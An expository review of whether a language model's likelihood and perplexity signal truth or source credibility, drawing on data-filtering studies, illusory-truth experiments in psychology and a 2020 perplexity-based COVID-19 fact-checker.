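# Model Likelihood as a Test of Source Credibility: Familiarity, Truth and Misinformation

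## What a language model's likelihood measures

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a sentence, it estimates how likely each possible next word is, and it can combine these probabilities to score how predictable a whole sentence or document is. Engineers first wanted such models for speech recognition and translation, but people have also used the score as an easily computed sign of whether a text deserves trust. Builders of training datasets have sorted web pages by it, and in 2020 and 2021 researchers built fact-checkers on it. Search systems and automated graders that contain language models may also favour predictable text, although nobody designed them to.

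Truth is only one of several things that affect the probability a language model gives a statement, and its effect is often weak. A model trained on a lot of mostly accurate writing should plausibly give accurate statements a higher probability than inaccurate ones. People similarly tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

### Likelihood and perplexity

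Language models work on tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word; as Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, explain, common words usually get a token of their own, while rare words break up into several. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model supplies the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. The chain rule of probability says that the product of these numbers is the probability of the whole text, its likelihood:

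P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every factor is below 1, so likelihood shrinks as a text gets longer, and a long and careful article will have a far lower likelihood than a short piece of nonsense. Perplexity corrects for length. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ln P(x₁) + … + ln P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] )

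Perplexity is the likelihood raised to the power −1/n, where n is the number of tokens. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it equivalently as the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. More predictable text has lower perplexity, with a minimum of 1 when every token has probability 1. A perplexity of 50 means the model did about as well as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step.

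In an invented example, a model splits "Whales are mammals." into four tokens and gives "Whales" a probability of 0.001, "are" 0.2, "mammals" 0.1 and the full stop 0.5. The likelihood of the sentence is 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. The negative natural logarithms of the four probabilities are 6.91, 1.61, 2.30 and 0.69. Their average is 2.88, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, about 17.8.

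The same calculation gives conditional likelihood, which is the likelihood of a text given other text placed before it. Putting a paragraph from an encyclopedia's article on whales first may raise the probability of "mammals" from 0.1 to 0.8, which makes the same sentence more probable. The preceding text might be evidence, a question, or a description of the kind of statement to expect.

### Wording, topic, frequency and truth

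Suppose the model gives "fish" a probability of 0.02 in place of "mammals", and "cetaceans" 0.002, with the other tokens as before. The perplexity is then 26.6 for "Whales are fish." and 47.3 for "Whales are cetaceans." The false sentence has the lower perplexity because its wording is more common. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described a related effect in multiple-choice tests. "Computer" and "PC" can name the same correct answer, but they split the probability, so a wrong answer with only one common name can get a higher probability than either.

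Raw likelihood is a poor guide even to grammar, which is part of wording. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) pooled grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences and tested how well probability told them apart. They used the AUC, which here is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, where 0.5 is guessing. No version of the score had an AUC above 0.75. But when they compared matched pairs of sentences that differed in little except the error, the models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability about 80% of the time. Probability did reflect grammar, but differences in what the pooled sentences were about had obscured this.

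A sentence's likelihood also depends on its topic. Hu and colleagues point out that "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", though both are good English, because people write about an unnamed "he" more often than about anyone called Cordelia. Topic can even make an impossible sentence more probable than a possible one. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared odd but possible sentences, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", with impossible ones, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake". The word "brake" is more closely related to cars than "explorer" is. In this comparison, the hardest in the study, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and the smaller models often did better than the larger ones.

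How often a claim appears in the training text affects its likelihood separately from its wording. If a statement appears many times, a model will predict its key word easily, whether the statement is a fact or a popular mistake. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the probabilities that several models gave to the decisive word in statements about city locations, medicines and definitions. True and false statements generally received the highest probabilities, fictional ones lower, and synthetic ones, made up for the experiment, the lowest. The probabilities distinguished familiar statements from unfamiliar ones more clearly than they distinguished true statements from false ones. In plain terms, likelihood comes closest to measuring familiarity, meaning how closely a text resembles what a reader or model has encountered before.

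Truth has some effect on a model's likelihoods. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence that stops just before the year. "1501" would be as fluent an ending as "1776", so a model that ranks "1776" first has learned some history as well as grammar. Frequency alone may explain this, since the right year is also the one that most texts give. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) uses a cleaner test, in which the correct and the corrupted answer appear equally often in the training text. A model that only matched frequencies would prefer the correct answer half the time, so any stronger preference needs another explanation. One possible explanation comes from *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), which found that false statements cluster. In a collection of annotated news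 articles, two event mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore improve its predictions by tracking whether the text so far has been accurate.

In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested how well perplexity separates true from false short factual statements. They used 48,680 sentences in eight languages and 12 models, each in two versions, with up to 14 billion parameters. The AUC was 0.64 on average, 0.72 in English and 0.56 in Hindi. Perplexity is therefore a modest signal of truth in English and close to guessing in Hindi, even though the Hindi sentences were translations of the same claims.

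Part of the weakness comes from the effects of wording and topic, which conditional likelihood can partly remove. Srey and colleagues scored each claim twice, once after a prompt describing factual statements and once after a prompt describing non-factual ones, and subtracted one log-likelihood from the other. A rare word lowers both scores by a similar amount, so its effect largely cancels. Used alone, the two scores had average AUCs of 0.63 and 0.60. The difference between them had an average AUC of 0.69, and 0.78 in English. The gain is useful, but the claims were short, self-contained sentences, which are the easiest material for such a test.

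### How averaging hides a false word

A false word is harder to detect in a longer text because perplexity averages over all the tokens. Suppose one token in a claim is false, and the model gives it a probability of 0.001 where the true one would have had 0.5. That factor of 500 is about as strong a signal as a single token can give. If nothing else changes, perplexity rises by a factor of 500 to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. This is about 1.86 for a 10-token claim and 1.03 for a 200-token passage.

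A perplexity of 12 would thus rise to about 22 in the short case and to 12.4 in the long one. No one could act on a 3% rise, because an unusual surname with the same low probability would produce the same rise. A passage that is accurate except for its most important sentence can score almost as well as a fully accurate one.

Fang and colleagues found this dilution when they studied how researchers evaluate models on long documents. In one test, a model had to find a number buried in a long text and repeat it in a stock sentence. Perplexity on the number's tokens closely tracked the model's accuracy, but perplexity on the rest of the sentence, which contained most of the tokens, was almost unrelated to accuracy. When they averaged perplexity over only the tokens that the model predicted much better with the long document in its context, the correlation between perplexity and performance on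 a standard benchmark went from almost none to −0.96. Their method selects tokens that depend on distant context, not tokens that carry a factual claim, but averaging over all tokens dilutes both kinds in the same way.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) also proved, in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, that this problem persists as models become more certain. They studied the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. For a wide class of transformers (the architecture behind most current language models), they showed that if a model can copy some endlessly long string with complete confidence, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though their perplexity falls towards the minimum of 1 as they get longer. Google's Gemma 3 4B behaved roughly this way when they compared a row of zeros with the same row ending in a one. As the rows grew, the model became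 less likely to produce the final one, and the perplexities of the two rows became more similar. The wrong bit still raises the perplexity, but its effect is bounded and is averaged over an ever longer string. The theorem is about a model's own copying errors, not false claims in human writing, so it supports only the point about averaging.

### Why low perplexity came to stand for quality

Researchers first used perplexity to compare language models, running several models over the same set of good text and preferring the one with the lowest score. Serrano and colleagues recall that for many years specialists thought language models were useful only for estimating fluency, for instance to help a translation system choose the more natural of two sentences. The test can easily be adapted to compare texts by running many of them through one model and preferring those with the lowest score.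 But perplexity also falls as a text becomes more similar to the model's training data, so ranking texts this way measures how closely they resemble that data.

Developers have used likelihood to sort web text by quality. Common Crawl, which publishes regular snapshots of the web, gathers billions of pages, including many keyword lists and cookie warnings, so developers who want to train models on them need an automatic way to sort them. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) trained small language models on Wikipedia in 48 languages. They used these models to compute the perplexity of web pages, then split the pages in each language into three equal parts, from lowest perplexity to highest: head, middle and tail. Journalism and other well-written text ended up in the head. Word representations trained on the English head scored 77.9 on a set of analogy questions, compared with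 62.0 for the tail, and the team judged perplexity a "relative good proxy for quality".

The team also found errors in the scoring. Conversational blog comments and specialist forums with their own jargon landed in the tail only because their vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's. The team therefore published the scores and let users decide what to remove.

*Rethinking KenLM* (2024) lists five later projects that filtered by perplexity with the same kind of small model. Since then, classifiers, which are models trained to label documents as good or bad, have partly replaced this method. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, describe the older statistical filters as gradually giving way, and according to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) most state-of-the-art models now train on data that a classifier has selected. The perplexity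 filters still in use don't always favour low perplexity. *SynthCoder* (2025), which describes a code-completion system, discarded the 5% of samples with the highest perplexity as probably faulty and the 5% with the lowest as material the model had already learned. The filtering had to be repeated for each family of models, because the same sample gets a different perplexity from each. It is also uncertain how much strict filtering matters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) trained models on larger and more loosely filtered collections than usual and found the process "surprisingly resilient".

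### Quality, truth and credibility

"Quality" in this work means roughly that a text is clean, fluent and useful to train on. Whether a claim is true depends on the world, not on the prose. The credibility of a source is how far it deserves to be believed, which depends on such things as its record, its methods and its willingness to correct mistakes. Even a careful newspaper sometimes prints a false sentence in excellent English, and a propaganda site prints many true sentences, such as the football results it copies.

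Likelihood does not directly measure credibility. The chain rule has no term for the source, so a sentence scored by itself gets the same likelihood whether it comes from a medical journal or a spam page. Putting the journal's name before the sentence gives a conditional likelihood, but this measures how well the sentence fits the text that usually follows such a name, and the score would be the same if the attribution were false.

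In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested how well a quality filter's scores tracked reliability. They rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, a classifier that separates Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from random web text. They ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference in scores between the two groups. On English-language exam essays, the question a student had answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. The filter was a classifier, so the results apply to perplexity filters only by analogy. But both methods favor text that resembles a reference collection, and an unreliable outlet can write in the same register as a reliable one.

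### Cue validity, and two ways to lower it

None of this makes perplexity useless as a sign of truth. A sign can be indirect and still work, as long as it goes together with the thing of interest often enough. Cue validity is the name for how well a sign, such as low perplexity, separates true from false statements in a given environment. For a filter that passes every claim below some perplexity threshold, Bayes' rule gives the share of passing claims that are true:

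P(true | pass) = P(pass | true) × P(true) / [P(pass | true) × P(true) + P(pass | false) × P(false)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 true and 400 false claims are in circulation, and that the threshold passes 75% of the true ones and 25% of the false ones. Then 450 true and 100 false claims get through, and 82% of what passes is true. Without the filter the figure would have been 60%. Now let the authors of the false claims rewrite them so that more of them pass, while the true claims and the threshold stay as they were:

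| Share of false claims that pass | True claims passing | False claims passing | Share of passing claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 75% | 450 | 300 | 60% |
| 90% | 450 | 360 | 56% |

When 75% of false claims pass the filter, a claim that passes is no more likely to be true than one picked at random. At 90% the filter does harm, because it rejects 150 true claims and only 40 false ones. 79% of the rejected claims are then true, and a reader would do better to trust those than the ones that pass. Passing the filter multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the ratio of the pass rate for true claims to the pass rate for false ones. That ratio starts at 3, falls to 1 at 75% and is about 0.83 at 90%.

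This example starts by assuming that perplexity separates true claims from false ones better than it does in measurements. If the scores of true and false claims followed two bell curves of equal width, pass rates of 75% and 25% would correspond to an AUC of about 0.83, well above the 0.72 that Srey and colleagues found for English.

Validity also depends on the environment, which can change even if no one rewrites any text. The original filter passes 75% of true claims and 25% of false ones, so if 900 of 1,000 claims are false, only a quarter of those that pass are true. Srey and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they converted their contrast between conditional likelihoods into a probability of truth. The conversion assumed that half of all claims were false. As they moved the real share towards 10% or 90%, the typical gap between stated probability and actual accuracy grew from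 about 0.1 to 0.4. The gap fell to as little as 0.04 when they supplied the correct share, but people checking claims in practice seldom know it.

One way an adversary can get a false claim past a likelihood test is to reword the text, keeping the claim, until it scores as predictable. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed that simple restyling can raise scores from today's classifiers. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of encyclopedia entries, with instructions to preserve the information, and the average score rose under all three classifiers they tried. At the usual cut-off, the classifiers admitted the restyled versions of roughly 5% to 7% of the documents that had originally scored clearly too low.

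The other way to raise a text's likelihood is to make its claim more common in the training data. If a claim appears in enough places that later models train on, its likelihood goes up in almost any wording. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious actors could manipulate web collections to promote an agenda, since nobody can check text by hand on that scale. Fitting a text to a model works immediately, but only for that text, and most reliably against that model. Spreading a claim has no effect until the next round of training, but it then raises the likelihood of every text that makes the claim, including those by people who repeat it in good faith.

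## Human experiments on repetition, ease of reading and belief

Repeating a claim affects people's judgments as well as a language model's scores, and psychologists first measured the effect on people in the 1970s. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked students to rate 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The statements were plausible claims, in areas such as politics, sport and the arts, that most students wouldn't know. One true statement was "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and a false one dated the founding of the People's Republic of China to 1947, two years too early. Twenty statements appeared in every session, and the other 40 were new each time.

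The students rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Their average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 in the first session to 4.6 in the second and 4.7 in the third, while their ratings of the unrepeated ones stayed level. The half-point rise was modest, but it occurred for false statements as well as true ones, so the students were responding to something other than accuracy.

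### From ease to belief

People might believe a repeated statement because they remember encountering it before and take that as confirmation. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, accept that this happens, but point out that repetition also raises belief in statements people don't recognise. The usual explanation is processing fluency, which is how easily a person reads or takes in a statement. An earlier encounter makes the statement easier to process, and the reader feels this ease without knowing its source and takes it as a sign that the statement is true.

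If that is right, anything that makes a statement easier to process should make it seem truer, even at a first reading. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this by changing only how legible the statements were. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in blue or red and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read against white. The students judged the more legible statements true more often than chance would predict, and the less legible ones about as often as chance.

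Other sources of ease have a similar effect. In an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, people found the saying "Birds of a feather flock together" more accurate than a version ending in "flock conjointly", which means the same but doesn't rhyme. Reber and Unkelbach also list the predictability of a word as a source of ease. Readers process "trail" more easily after "The hikers got lost when they lost the" than after "He helped the company build a new". Predictability is the closest human counterpart to conditional likelihood, since how expected a word is depends on the words before it. According to Reber and Unkelbach, people seem unable to tell these sources of ease apart.

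*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) describes another explanation besides fluency, a referential theory in which repeating a statement strengthens the links in memory between the things it mentions. This fits the finding that a paraphrase raises belief about as much as an exact repetition. It also fits evidence that people don't believe a statement more after encountering an earlier one that mentioned the same things but connected them in an inconsistent way. The two explanations are compatible, because strong links in memory can also make a statement easier to process.

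### How large the effect is

Psychologists express the size of the effect in standard deviations so that they can compare studies with different rating scales. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies. People's ratings of the same statement rose by 0.39 standard deviations between the first and second encounter, and people rated repeated statements 0.50 standard deviations higher than new ones. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.50 means that a random repeated statement gets a higher rating than a random new one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

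Ye and colleagues analyzed a much larger set of 182 studies from 1977 to 2025, with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, a pattern that can arise when researchers leave weak results unpublished. After a correction for this, the average effect was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. By the same conversion, a repeated statement is rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time. Legibility had a smaller effect than repetition, at 0.13 in Reber and Schwarz's experiment, or about 54%.

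These averages combine studies with very different results. Ye and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.41 for standard statements, such as trivia, but only 0.17 for news headlines. They suggest that the effect is smaller for headlines because researchers seldom selected them for ambiguity, and because the look of a social media post may make readers more cautious. Repetition also has diminishing returns. EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect* describes a 2020 study that repeated statements up to 27 times. The largest increase came at the second encounter, and later ones added little.

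### Knowledge, plausibility and unreliable sources

Hasher and colleagues chose statements whose truth the students were unlikely to know, so knowledge might still have protected people from the effect of repetition. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested statements such as one that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition made such statements more believable even to some people who could name the skirt correctly when asked. Researchers still disagree about why. Fazio's team favoured a model in which people can rely on fluency without first consulting what they know. Later experiments with 324 participants supported a model in which knowledge takes precedence, and repetition can affect belief when people fail to recall the relevant fact.

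Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) extended the finding to fake news headlines. *That's just like, your opinion, man* lists their study among several replications. However, Ye and colleagues note that repetition has not reliably raised belief in extremely implausible statements.

Such statements may be less of an exception than they look. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* describes a model in which repetition adds the same amount to every statement's underlying plausibility, and people call a statement true with a probability that depends on that plausibility. Repetition therefore changes answers most when about half of people would have said "true" without it. Suppose, for illustration, that plausibility follows a bell curve and repetition adds 0.3 standard deviations. If 50% of people believed a statement at first, repetition would raise that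 share to 62%. If 2% believed it at first, the share would rise only to 4%. A small experiment could easily miss the second change, even though it would double the number of believers in a large population.

People also have trouble remembering that a source is unreliable. In an experiment by Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992), recounted by Reber and Unkelbach, a male voice read half of the statements and a female voice read the other half. Participants were told that everything one voice said was true and everything the other said was false. Later, they were more likely to judge a statement true if the false voice had read it than if they had never heard it. The statements still felt familiar, but participants apparently no longer remembered which voice had read them.

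Not all studies that marked a source as unreliable found this result. Ye and colleagues pooled 16 estimates from such studies and found that the marking reduced the repetition effect by 0.73, which is more than the usual size of the effect. The benefit may depend on people remembering the marking when they judge the statement. In ordinary life, people often meet a claim again weeks later, in a different place, and have probably forgotten who first made it.

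### When fluency deserves trust

Reber and Unkelbach argue that experiments like these make fluency look like a worse guide to truth than it is. Researchers typically choose which statements to repeat without regard to whether they are true, so repetition cannot carry any information about truth. In everyday life it can, because most people usually say what they believe, and much of what they believe is correct.

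Errors also tend to be scattered. The present height of the Great Pyramid has one correct figure, which Reber and Unkelbach give as 138.75 metres, and many plausible wrong ones. If people make independent mistakes, no single wrong figure gets repeated as often as the right one. For example, if 60 of 100 texts give the correct height and the other 40 are spread evenly over 20 wrong figures, the correct figure appears 30 times as often as any wrong one. True statements also fit together better than a mixture of true and false ones, and people process coherent material more easily.

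A cue can therefore be useful to people who don't know why it works. Reber and Unkelbach compare relying on fluency to using recognition to guess a city's size. German students, who often knew only San Diego, did better than American students, who knew both cities, when asked whether San Diego or San Antonio was larger. Large cities appear in newspapers more often, so when a foreigner recognises only one of two cities, it is usually the larger one.

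To say when fluency justifies belief, Reber and Unkelbach borrow a standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. They set the bar at better than chance. Let t be the share of true statements among those a person has met before, all of which they assume to be equally fluent, and let j be the share of these that the person judges true. If a person is equally likely to accept true and false ones, the probability of a correct judgment is:

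P(correct) = t × j + (1 − t) × (1 − j)

This can be rearranged to show the condition directly:

P(correct) = 1/2 + 2 × (t − 1/2) × (j − 1/2)

Anyone who tends to believe fluent statements has a j above one half. The last term is then positive exactly when most of the statements the person has met are true (t above one half). Reber and Unkelbach take j to be 60%, because 71 students in an earlier experiment judged 58.7% of previously seen statements true. With that j, a person judges 58% of statements correctly if 90% of them are true, whereas someone who believed every statement would judge 90% correctly.

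Fluency can meet this threshold without being a good way to separate true statements from false ones. The calculation assumes that meeting a false statement makes it just as fluent as meeting a true one, so fluency has no cue validity among the statements a person has met. If someone has met 90 true statements and 10 false ones, believing all the fluent ones makes them right 90% of the time, but so does believing all 100 regardless of fluency. The scattering of errors matters because it gives true statements more repetitions than false ones, which may make them more fluent.

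In a footnote, Reber and Unkelbach print a reviewer's calculation for the opposite case. The reviewer considers all possible statements and assumes that only one in 1,000 is true. A third of the true statements become fluent, but only one in 1,000 of the false ones does. Fluency then separates true from false very well, raising the probability of truth from 0.1% to about 25%, but a fluent statement is still more likely to be false than true. Reber and Unkelbach reply that the relevant statements for an individual are the ones he or she has actually encountered.

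For this set, the share of true statements is probably high, but they have little direct evidence of how high. They cite a comparison of cancer information on Wikipedia and in a professionally maintained database, which found inaccuracy rates below 2% in both. That suggests most people can safely trust familiar statements from an encyclopedia, but it is less informative about advertisements or rumours.

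### A manipulated environment

Someone who deliberately repeats false claims can make the condition fail, but would find it hard to do so for everything a person believes. Suppose a reader has met 900 true and 100 false statements. A campaign would have to show that reader another 800 false statements to reduce the share of true ones to half. If it showed 1,000 instead, the share would be 45%, and a reader who believes 60% of fluent statements would be right 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

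A campaign about a single topic needs far fewer false statements to mislead a reader. If the reader sees ten statements about a recent event in addition to the original 1,000, and eight of the ten are false, the overall share of true statements falls only from 90% to 89%, so trusting fluency still looks justified. On that topic, however, only 20% of familiar statements are true. A reader who believes 60% of them is right 44% of the time, and one who believes them all is right 20% of the time. A high overall share of true statements therefore gives a reader little protection on a new or obscure subject, about which few true statements have circulated.

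Coordination also removes the advantage that true claims have when errors are scattered. In the pyramid example, a campaign that placed one wrong figure in another 100 texts would make that figure more common than the correct one, by at least 100 mentions to 60. Reber and Unkelbach allow for this by saying that true statements should prevail unless a specific falsehood has become established. They name product marketing and political campaigns as exceptions to their argument. They add that authoritarian governments not only spread false information but also suppress true information, so people never become familiar with the truth.

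Honest media can also distort what people find familiar. Reber and Unkelbach cite a comparison in which stomach cancer caused about five times as many deaths as homicide but received far less media coverage.

Readers don't seem to adjust automatically when more of what they see is false. Across the studies Ye and colleagues analysed, the share of true statements had no detectable influence on the size of the repetition effect. The estimate is imprecise, though, and participants usually had no way to check which statements were true.

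### Fluency as a learned cue

People can learn to adjust how they use fluency if they get feedback. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people trust fluency only because they have learned that fluent statements tend to be true. If so, they should learn to distrust it when fluent statements tend to be false.

He first gave participants statements whose truth they already knew, such as "A day has 24 h" and "Aluminum is heavier than gold". One group saw all the true statements in high contrast, which made them easy to read, and all the false ones in low contrast. The other group saw the reverse. He then showed both groups statements whose truth they were unlikely to know, such as one on how cactuses reproduce. The first group judged easily read statements true more often, as usual, while the second group judged hard-to-read ones true more often. In a further experiment,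 participants who had learned from colour contrast to associate ease of reading with falsehood also became less inclined to believe repeated statements.

The link between ease and truth is therefore not fixed. Skurnik and colleagues (2000), whose work Reber and Unkelbach also describe, found that when participants believed most familiar statements were false, they treated familiarity as a sign of falsehood. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* likewise argues that the effect of ease depends on what people have learned from their environment, and rejects the view that ease simply makes everything seem better.

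People may find it harder to unlearn the link between repetition and truth than the link between text contrast and truth. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2016) reports two experiments in which participants learned to associate fluency with falsehood. The association was harder to learn when the training used repetition instead of contrast, and an association learned from contrast did not carry over to repetition, contrary to Unkelbach's result. One possible reason is that people have a lifetime of evidence that repeated statements are usually true, and much less experience of using coloured text as a cue.

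The reversal also depended on unusually good feedback. Unkelbach's participants knew the answer to every training statement, whereas the target of a propaganda campaign seldom finds out which familiar claims were false. Distrusting fluency everywhere would not help either. In an environment where 90% of familiar statements are true, a reader who believed only 40% of them would be right just 42% of the time. A useful correction must apply only where familiar claims are unreliable. Reber and Unkelbach suggest that people can learn such limits, as experienced readers of murder mysteries do when they dismiss the obvious suspect.

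### What reduces the effect

Asking people to judge whether a statement is true when they first meet it greatly reduces the later effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect under different conditions during that first encounter:

| Condition during the first encounter | Effect of repetition | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| An unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement is | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
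| Judging whether the statement is true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| No warning that some statements may be false | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
| A general warning that some may be false | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| No sign of whether the particular statement is true | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| A sign that the particular statement is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

People who judge a claim's truth when they first see it probably recall what they know about the subject, so they rely less on fluency. But the benefit appears to fade after about two days, so it may not last until they see the claim again. Paying people for accurate answers does not remove the effect of repetition either.

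General warnings made no reliable difference once Ye and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. A warning just before the final judgment seemed to do nothing, since the repetition effect was 0.38 with one and 0.37 without. The evidence is incomplete because only 204 of the 366 effect sizes came with information about whether participants were warned at first exposure. Some individual experiments have found that an early warning helps.

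Signs that a particular statement was false worked much better, and on average they reversed the effect, so that people rated those statements as less true than new ones. Correcting people at the end of the first session reduced the effect by 1.12, and qualifying phrases such as "it is unlikely that" reduced it by 0.57. Labels attached to a statement made no reliable difference. Each of these estimates rests on seven or fewer effect sizes. The wording of a label may also matter. In an experiment that Ye and colleagues cite, a note that fact-checkers disputed a headline had little impact, while the word "false" eliminated the effect. Specific corrections also require someone to check the claim first, which people can avoid when they rely on a quick cue like fluency.

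### Felt ease and computed scores

Human fluency and a model's perplexity both respond to predictable wording and earlier exposure. However, *Fluency, prediction and motivation* defines processing fluency as a subjective experience of ease, whereas perplexity is a computed score. Printing a sentence in pale yellow makes it harder for a person to read but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Reading a sentence once can also make it easier for a person to read minutes later, but a model's parameters don't change when it scores a text.

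How easy something feels to process also depends on what a person expected. In an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants pronounced real words, made-up words that were easy to say, such as "hension", and made-up words that were hard to say. The real words were the easiest to process, but participants most often falsely remembered seeing the easy made-up words, apparently because they had not expected nonsense to be so easy. Perplexity does not include a comparison with expectations, though a program can be designed to compare a text's score with what is normal for its topic or style.

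Some of the effect of repetition on people's beliefs may not depend on a statement feeling easier to read. *Truth by Repetition … without repetition* examines how people judge the truth of a statement when they are only told that it has been repeated. They can then reason about why someone would repeat it, and may decide that the repetition is good evidence that it is true or no evidence.

People can also discount a cue when they know that something else produced it. They recognise the name Chernobyl but do not conclude that it is a large city, because they know it is famous for a nuclear accident. A filter that accepts every text below a certain perplexity does not take into account whether a text is predictable because it is accurate or because people have copied it many times.

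## Fact-checking by perplexity, 2020 and 2021

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020) in Hong Kong built a fact-checker around a perplexity threshold of this kind. In *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, they proposed treating perplexity as "a degree of falseness". Fact-checking programs usually learn from thousands of claims that people have labelled true or false, but no such collection existed for the new disease. Perplexity seemed to offer a way to start checking claims without one.

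The team reasoned that accurate texts seldom put a subject next to something false about it, so a model trained on such texts should assign false claims low probability. When they gave their model the words "5G communication transmits", it assigned "information" a probability of 0.7 and "COVID-19" 0.0002. Their hypothesis covered only models that had first been given relevant evidence, so it did not address whether ordinary training alone favours truth.

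### How the 2020 system worked

The team first chose documents for the system to draw evidence from. For scientific claims, such as the myth that drinking bleach prevents COVID-19, they used CORD-19, a collection of over 59,000 scholarly articles on coronaviruses. For political claims they used PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site whose journalists publish excerpts from their sources alongside each verdict. The team kept the excerpts and left out the journalists' paragraph justifying the verdict.

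For each claim, the program ranked sentences by TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight, and kept the top ten. It then filtered out four kinds of sentence: quotations from sources with low credibility, such as memes and social media posts; statements by the person who had made the claim; sentences identical to the claim; and questions. The three highest-ranked remaining sentences became the evidence. For a claim that the virus had reached Mississippi and was airborne, the filter removed a sentence quoting the Facebook post behind the rumour. The program instead used a sentence saying that the state appeared to have no confirmed cases as of 3 March.

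The team used the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters that OpenAI released before the pandemic. They pooled the evidence for all the claims and continued training the model on it, without using the claims themselves or their labels. Five passes through the evidence worked best, probably because the model learned too little from fewer passes and fitted those particular sentences too closely with more. The team then used the model to compute each claim's perplexity and classified the claim as false if the score was above a threshold.

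The team called the method unsupervised, but they needed labels to choose the threshold. They used four-fold cross-validation, which sets the threshold on some labelled claims and tests it on the others, in rotation. The thresholds lay between 15 and 24. The team also chose the number of training passes by comparing final results, which may have slightly inflated the reported scores.

"COVID-19 spreads from person to person" had a perplexity of 3.4, while a claim that people could catch the disease by ordering products from overseas had a perplexity of 556.2. All 13 false examples in the paper's appendix scored above 40, and all 14 true ones scored below 27. These published examples make the system look more accurate than it was on the full set of claims.

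### Results beside a constant answer

On the scientific claims, the system was right 75.4% of the time. Always answering "false" would have been right 71.1% of the time, or on six fewer claims, since 101 of the 142 claims were false. On the political claims, the system was right 74.4% of the time, while always answering "false" would have been right 77.4% of the time, since 263 of the 340 claims were false.

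The system compared more favorably with other trained fact-checkers. On the scientific claims, the best of the four that the team tested reached 64.8% accuracy, which was also below the score for always giving the same answer. On the political claims, two classifiers trained on about 10,000 earlier PolitiFact claims beat perplexity, with accuracies of 80.3% and 78.5%.

Lee and colleagues also reported macro-F1, and in their 2021 paper they gave it priority over accuracy because some of their datasets had many more claims with one label than the other. F1 is calculated separately for each label, as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims given the label that were labelled correctly) and recall (the share of claims that should have the label that were given it). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On the political claims,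 always answering "false" gives an F1 of 87.2% for false claims and zero for true ones, for a macro-F1 of 43.6%. The perplexity system scored 58.8%. On the scientific claims, it scored 69.8%, compared with 41.6% for the constant answer.

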